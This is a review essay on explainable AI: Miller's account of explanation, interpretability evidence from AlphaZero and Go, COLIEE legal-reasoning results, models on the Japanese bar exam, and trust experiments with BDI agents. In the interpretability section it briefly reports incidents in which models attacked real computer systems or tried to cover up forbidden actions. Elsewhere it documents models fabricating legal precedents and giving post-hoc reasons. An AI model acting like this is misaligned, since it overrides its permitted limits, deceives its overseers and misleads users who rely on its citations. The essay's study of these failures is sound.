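Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, starts from how people explain things to one another. Atakishiyev and colleagues summarize his three main findings: people ask why one thing happened instead of another, they select one or two causes instead of listing them all, and they explain in conversation, with the listener's knowledge in mind. His best argument is that an explanation can be correct and complete and still fail to answer the question someone asked.

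Formal XAI has borrowed from this. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values, if allowed to change, could change the output. The flagged patient has two such sets, PSA alone and the scan together with family history. These explain why the patient was flagged instead of not flagged. But the patient may want to know why the doctor suspects cancer instead of harmless enlargement, and the classifier has no category for enlargement.

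It can also mislead him about what to do. Some drugs for an enlarged prostate lower PSA, so he could take one and no longer be flagged while still having the tumour. To see why this is a bad idea, he needs a causal model in which the tumour raises PSA but lowering PSA does not remove the tumour.

Goebel has little reason to resist Miller's account of explanation as a social process, since the framework paper adopts it as a blueprint for its highest level. The paper also cites a dialogue system by Bex and Walton that lets the person receiving an explanation challenge it. Goebel and Miller would disagree over what the conversation draws on. Miller's findings describe the form of a good answer, but a fluent answer about enlargement could have that form and still be wrong. An explicit model gives the patient something to check the answer against, though the model can also be wrong, as in the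 kimono case.

### The claim about AlphaGo

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for structure that people can understand. Their best argument is that they study what actually produced the output. They can test an interpretation by altering the network's internal activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Their work bears directly on Goebel and colleagues' 2018 complaint that AlphaGo and DeepStack lack an internal model, that their representations defy human interpretation, and that such systems "can not help humans improve".

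Most of the later evidence comes from chess, and much of it from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. The search must represent the positions that legal moves lead to, which is a model of the game in an ordinary sense. The 2018 claim is easier to defend if "internal model" means a readable account of strategy.

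Even then, the evidence has not supported it well. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations, although the network was not trained on human games. Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of planning within a chess network and found components that pass information from the square of a move two turns ahead back to the square of the move under consideration. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their analysis and finds that the network's learned preferences can override the result of its look-ahead, so the look-ahead does not explain every move.

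Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn from AlphaZero. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games did.

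Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group to rule this out. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and according to the 2023 preprint, the players often mentioned that move in their comments after training but chose another. The reported standard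 error of 0.12 puzzles per concept looks too small. Given those gains and losses, it should be at least 0.32 if each concept counts once, although the average gain of 0.85 would still be more than twice that.

The experiment partly supports Goebel's later remark that AlphaGo is a performer and not a teacher. AlphaZero did not explain anything; researchers extracted the concepts with a post-hoc method that provides no written description. Their attempt to describe one was "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The grandmasters had to work out the idea from examples.

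The evidence from Go is stronger and counts against the claim that such systems cannot help people improve. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years. Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to such an engine with players in the Korean army who did not, and the army players showed no significant improvement. Go players were therefore already improving with the help of engines that imitated AlphaGo when Goebel and colleagues published their claim in 2018.

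Those players learned without a model-based explanation, which challenges the view that a system needs one to have instructional value. But doctors cannot experiment on patients the way Go players can test an engine's suggestion in their next game. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as still a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing how people solve problems.

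### Interpretability in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how much of a neural network they can understand. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly describe the neurons of language models as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and describing each neuron still falls far short of explaining how millions of them produce one answer.

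Two large laboratories have become less ambitious about interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks, and now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

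Goebel could fairly say that these teams are debugging, and that a list of readable neurons is still an explanation of mechanism. But the line between mechanism and meaning is less clear than it was in 2020. When researchers can identify the concepts a network represents and check whether changing them changes the output, their account of the mechanism is partly in terms of the subject matter. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading such concepts from a language model's intermediate layers. The framework paper's warning against treating a mechanism's behaviour as meaning still applies, because a network's representation of a concept can be wrong.

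When a model behaves unexpectedly, Lindsey's investigators also look for the cause, much as Goebel recommends. The networks they study weren't built from explicit models, so testing hypotheses about a system doesn't require building it from an explicit model of its subject, even if a patient who wants to know about his prostate still needs such a model.

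## Evidence from competitions and user experiments

Goebel has helped run a public test of machine legal reasoning since 2014. According to Amii, he and Ken Satoh founded COLIEE, the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment, in response to a failed bar exam. The first editions used only Japanese civil law, and the organisers added Canadian case law in 2018. By 2022 the competition drew 25 teams from universities and companies (Amii, 2022).

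### What COLIEE grades

*Overview and Discussion of the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2021*, by Rabelo, Goebel and colleagues, describes a competition in which systems have to find the relevant law and then decide what follows from it. In the Canadian half, a system retrieves earlier cases and then looks for an entailment between an earlier case and a new one. In the Japanese half, it retrieves articles of the Civil Code and uses them to answer a yes-or-no question.

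A question in this style might supply Article 698, the rule about rescuers, and ask whether the bystander in the kimono case owes damages if there was a car. The correct answer is no. Theorist would have to derive that answer from its rules, and anyone could read the derivation. A COLIEE system only has to output "no", and it gets the same mark whether it applied the article properly, relied on a similar question in its training data, or guessed.

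Current systems do very well on these terms. The winning entry in the 2026 statute entailment task answered 96.3% of the questions correctly, ahead of 32 other submissions. It combined nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from three families, all predating a cutoff of 15 July 2025. The same team scored 79.3% when its system also had to find the articles. After the competition, it raised that to 91.5% with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and a prompt that set out the legal reasoning in steps. A lawyer can use the 96.3% to estimate how often the system will answer questions of this kind correctly, but not to learn why a particular answer was "no". With nine models involved, it also isn't obvious which model's reasoning would count as the reason.

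Yoshinobu Kano, one of the organisers, raised a similar point in his slides on the 2024 competition. *Task 4* gives a short history, from conventional language processing up to 2019, through pretrained models and ensembles, to large language models in 2023. One of the open questions he lists is "What are the LLMs doing?"

Scores can also depend heavily on how a team words its prompt. In the 2026 task on Canadian case entailment, one team scored an F1 of 0.343, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses correct items or includes wrong ones. The team later changed only the prompt, letting the model select several paragraphs instead of one, and the score rose to 0.555, above the best official entry's 0.490. A low score in such a competition is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do the reasoning.

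A pilot task in 2026 came closer to grading reasons by asking systems to predict whether a court would find a tort (a civil wrong) and to pick out the claims behind the verdict. The strongest system, an unofficial entry, predicted 73.1% of verdicts correctly and reached an F1 of 68.2% on the claims. It used its predictions about the claims to refine its verdict, so the reasons it selected had at least some influence on the result. However, picking out the claims a court accepted is easier than explaining why the court should accept them.

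### Whether language models fail at abduction

*LLMs for legal reasoning*, a 2025 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, divides legal reasoning into three types, which Red Sky Alliance's *Can AI Think Like a Judge?* summarises. The kimono case can illustrate them. Case-based reasoning would mean finding earlier disputes about rescuers and seeing how courts decided them. Rule-based reasoning would mean applying Article 698 to agreed facts. Abductive reasoning would mean trying to work out what happened at the roadside, where either a rescue or an angry shove would explain the tear.

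According to Red Sky Alliance, a cyber-threat intelligence company, Goebel's team tested AI systems on bar exam problems and found that they "consistently failed at abductive reasoning". The summary doesn't include the models tested, their scores or the number of questions. The article's subtitle, "A unified framework and future perspectives", fits a conceptual paper better than an experiment. The division into three types of reasoning is useful whether or not anyone ran tests, but this account has too little detail to establish that language models fail at abductive reasoning.

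COLIEE's entailment tasks can't settle the matter either, because they test whether a system can work out what follows from a given rule, not whether it can find what would explain an outcome. A system could answer every statute question correctly without ever generating the hypothesis that the bystander stumbled.

Red Sky Alliance also reports that AI does worst at deciding whether someone broke the law, and Winsome Marketing's *AI Can Read Every Law Ever Written* repeats the claim. Given the 2026 statute results, the claim no longer holds for yes-or-no legal questions in general, but it may hold up better for real disputes. In the statute task the facts are given in the question, while a court has to decide between competing accounts of them, and on court verdicts the best system was right only 73.1% of the time. The two tasks use different data, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure the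 difficulty of abduction, though it is what one would expect if working out the facts were the harder part.

### The Japanese bar exam

The Japanese bar exam has a multiple-choice part and an essay part, and researchers have recently tested language models on both. In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues, including Satoh (2025), split ten years of multiple-choice questions into 3,464 true-or-false statements. Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, kept the original format, in which a candidate usually must judge several statements together. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had law professors mark the essay answers.

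| Test | Best result | Model | Reasons graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false statements, 2015–2024 | F1 of 0.861 | Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | No |
| Multiple-choice part, 2024 | 96 of 175 points (pass mark 93) | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | No |
| Essays, 2021–2023 | 37.1 of 100 on average | Claude 3 Opus with sample answers and statutes | Yes |

Cao and colleagues told the models to output only 1 or 0, without explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually added its reasons after the digit anyway. The scoring treated every such reply as "false", so the model's F1 was 0.055. It scored 0.751 when the prompt included four examples of bare answers. The lower score almost entirely reflects the model's failure to follow the output format rather than its ability to answer the legal questions.

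Shin's model passed by a small margin, averaging 94.7 points over three runs. It got just under half of the questions exactly right, which was enough because the exam gives partial credit. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier exams answers each question, then reviews its answer and changes it only if it is clearly wrong. The review added 2.4 points on average. Shin infers that the model must reason internally about each statement, since memorised answer patterns could not produce such results. This is plausible, but Shin told the model in both prompts not to explain its answers, so there is no stated reasoning to examine.

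The essays are the best evidence here on whether models can justify a legal conclusion. Choi and colleagues collected 189 answers to 21 questions from GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Some prompts included sample answers, and some also included the relevant statutes. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam any mark under 25 is an immediate failure. The professors rated 5.3% of the answers good and none excellent. The models did especially badly on the Civil Code, the subject of COLIEE's statute tasks. The highest average on Civil Code questions for any combination of model and prompt was 18.3.

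A law graduate then checked every law and precedent the models had cited. Of 441 references to precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false. Of the references to laws, 14.8% were false. Supplying the statutes cut Claude 3 Opus's rate of false citations from 17.6% to 5.1%, which supports Goebel's view that a system needs explicit knowledge of its subject. Having the statutes helped the models less with applying the law. In the professors' written comments, complaints about missing or incorrect statutes fell from about 34% of answers to 17%, but complaints about weak application to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%.

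These results do not show that language models in general cannot write legal arguments. One professor marked each subject, so a severe marker could have lowered the scores. The models are also old, and o3 did far better on essays elsewhere. When Blair-Stanek, Tobin and their colleagues gave o3 their own American law school exams in 2025, its grades ranged from A+ to B on the same curve as their students (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026, *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*). They ran o3 at its highest reasoning setting, while Choi and colleagues used the default. A general inability to reason about law would not explain the difference, which may come from the reasoning setting, the language or how much Japanese law was in the training data.

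### Do explanations make people trust a system?

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, tested how explanations affect the people who receive them, which COLIEE and the bar exam do not. The agents in the study suit Goebel's argument unusually well. A BDI agent chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its program is a tree of goals, with conditions for each way of achieving them, and software can read the reasons for an action directly from the tree.

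In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own card. A full explanation has six parts, including that Ann was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the contrastive explanation keeps only the two relevant parts: the agent's own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it. Both explanations are faithful because they come from the structure that produced the action.

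Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The length of the contrastive explanations levelled off once the full ones had more than about ten parts. He then recruited people online and gave each person full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, and rated their trust. After exclusions, 104 of the 161 responses remained, or about 35 per group.

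| Median trust (1 to 5) | Contrastive | None | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

(The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in the opposite order in another passage. They are the lowest in their row either way.)

People trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read nothing. Yet participants significantly preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one in those same two scenarios.

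In one of these scenarios, the contrastive explanation told people why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. Winikoff suggests that few participants had expected it to throw the pancake, and the explanation didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. He recommends letting people name the alternative they have in mind. This is good evidence for Goebel's emphasis on questioning, but it is indirect because participants couldn't ask questions.

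Other studies that Winikoff cites support the same conclusion. Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, perhaps because they repeated what people already knew. In Omeiza and colleagues' experiment on automated driving, contrastive explanations didn't improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they helped people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss. That result matters for law, where someone may need to decide who is at fault without caring much about trust.

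The samples limit what these findings can show. Winikoff excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, because their short and long trust ratings disagreed. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can bias a comparison. Only one of six scenarios showed a significant effect on how well people felt they understood the system (p = 0.041). If there were no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. People who trusted technology in general also tended to trust the robot (a correlation of 0.52) and, less strongly, the drone (0.38).

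### More trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when a person relies on a system because it is reliable, and stops relying on it when it isn't. Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts, 80 of them right, and its users accept 70% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones. An explanation that raises both figures to 90% increases trust, but users then accept 18 wrong verdicts instead of 14. An explanation would be more valuable if it raised acceptance of right verdicts and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even if average trust stayed the same.

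Winikoff's experiment cannot distinguish between these two effects because he treated both systems as trustworthy. More trust was therefore appropriate, but a persuasive and false explanation might have raised trust just as much. An experiment to test whether an explanation helps people judge a system would need some scenarios that contain mistakes. Similarly, the lower confidence that followed full explanations was a bad outcome here, but it might have been a good one if the drone had been searching in the wrong place.

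This makes it hard to defend, in law or medicine, the framework paper's remark that an explanation need not be factual if it satisfies the explainee. The bar exam essays contain many explanations of this kind. An invented Supreme Court decision looks like a proper legal reason and may satisfy a client who cannot look it up. Even the professors' marks did not closely track the accuracy of the citations. Without examples or statutes in the prompt, o3 averaged 29.8 and GPT-4o 16.2, yet 34.7% of o3's citations were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's. The better answers generally contained more false authorities, partly because o3 cited far more authorities overall.

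Two of the measures the same paper proposes, task performance and the ability to correct errors, would reveal this problem. They suit Goebel's purposes better than measures of trust or satisfaction. A lawyer who finds the false precedent has benefited from being able to question the answer, even though she trusts the system less afterwards.

### Have chat models reached the dialogue level?

Chat models now offer the open-ended conversation that Level 4 of the framework paper describes, but the scheme does not address the quality of their replies. A reply can be wrong about the subject, as when a model cites a precedent that does not exist, or wrong about the model itself, when it gives a reason that had no part in producing the answer. The second failure is harder to detect because the stated reason may be legally sound.

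Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, usually gives the digit first and then a post-hoc explanation from the same system that made the decision. A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation written after the "1" cannot have produced it. The explanation may still correctly describe what happened inside the network, but the reply alone is not enough to establish that.

Models that reason in writing before they answer have an advantage. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1's F1 rose from 0.799 to 0.861 when it could reason first, with the same four examples in the prompt. The reasoning therefore seems to contribute to the answers, although the average doesn't show which steps mattered in a given case. The advantage also shrinks if newer models write out less of their reasoning, as Lindsey reported.

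A user can still test a stated reason, much as the woman tested the rescue story by denying that there was a car. If a model's stated reason for finding that the bystander owes nothing is that he was preventing imminent harm, the user can remove the car from the question and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't decide it. A changed answer is some evidence for the reason, though other parts of the question may also have mattered. Most people will not run such tests during a conversation, and a defendant may have no access to the system.

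Winikoff's agents give faithful reasons, but the participants could not choose their own questions. A language model could translate a person's question into a contrastive question that the agent can answer from its goal tree, then put the answer into ordinary words. If both translations were accurate, the person could have a conversation and check it against an explicit model.
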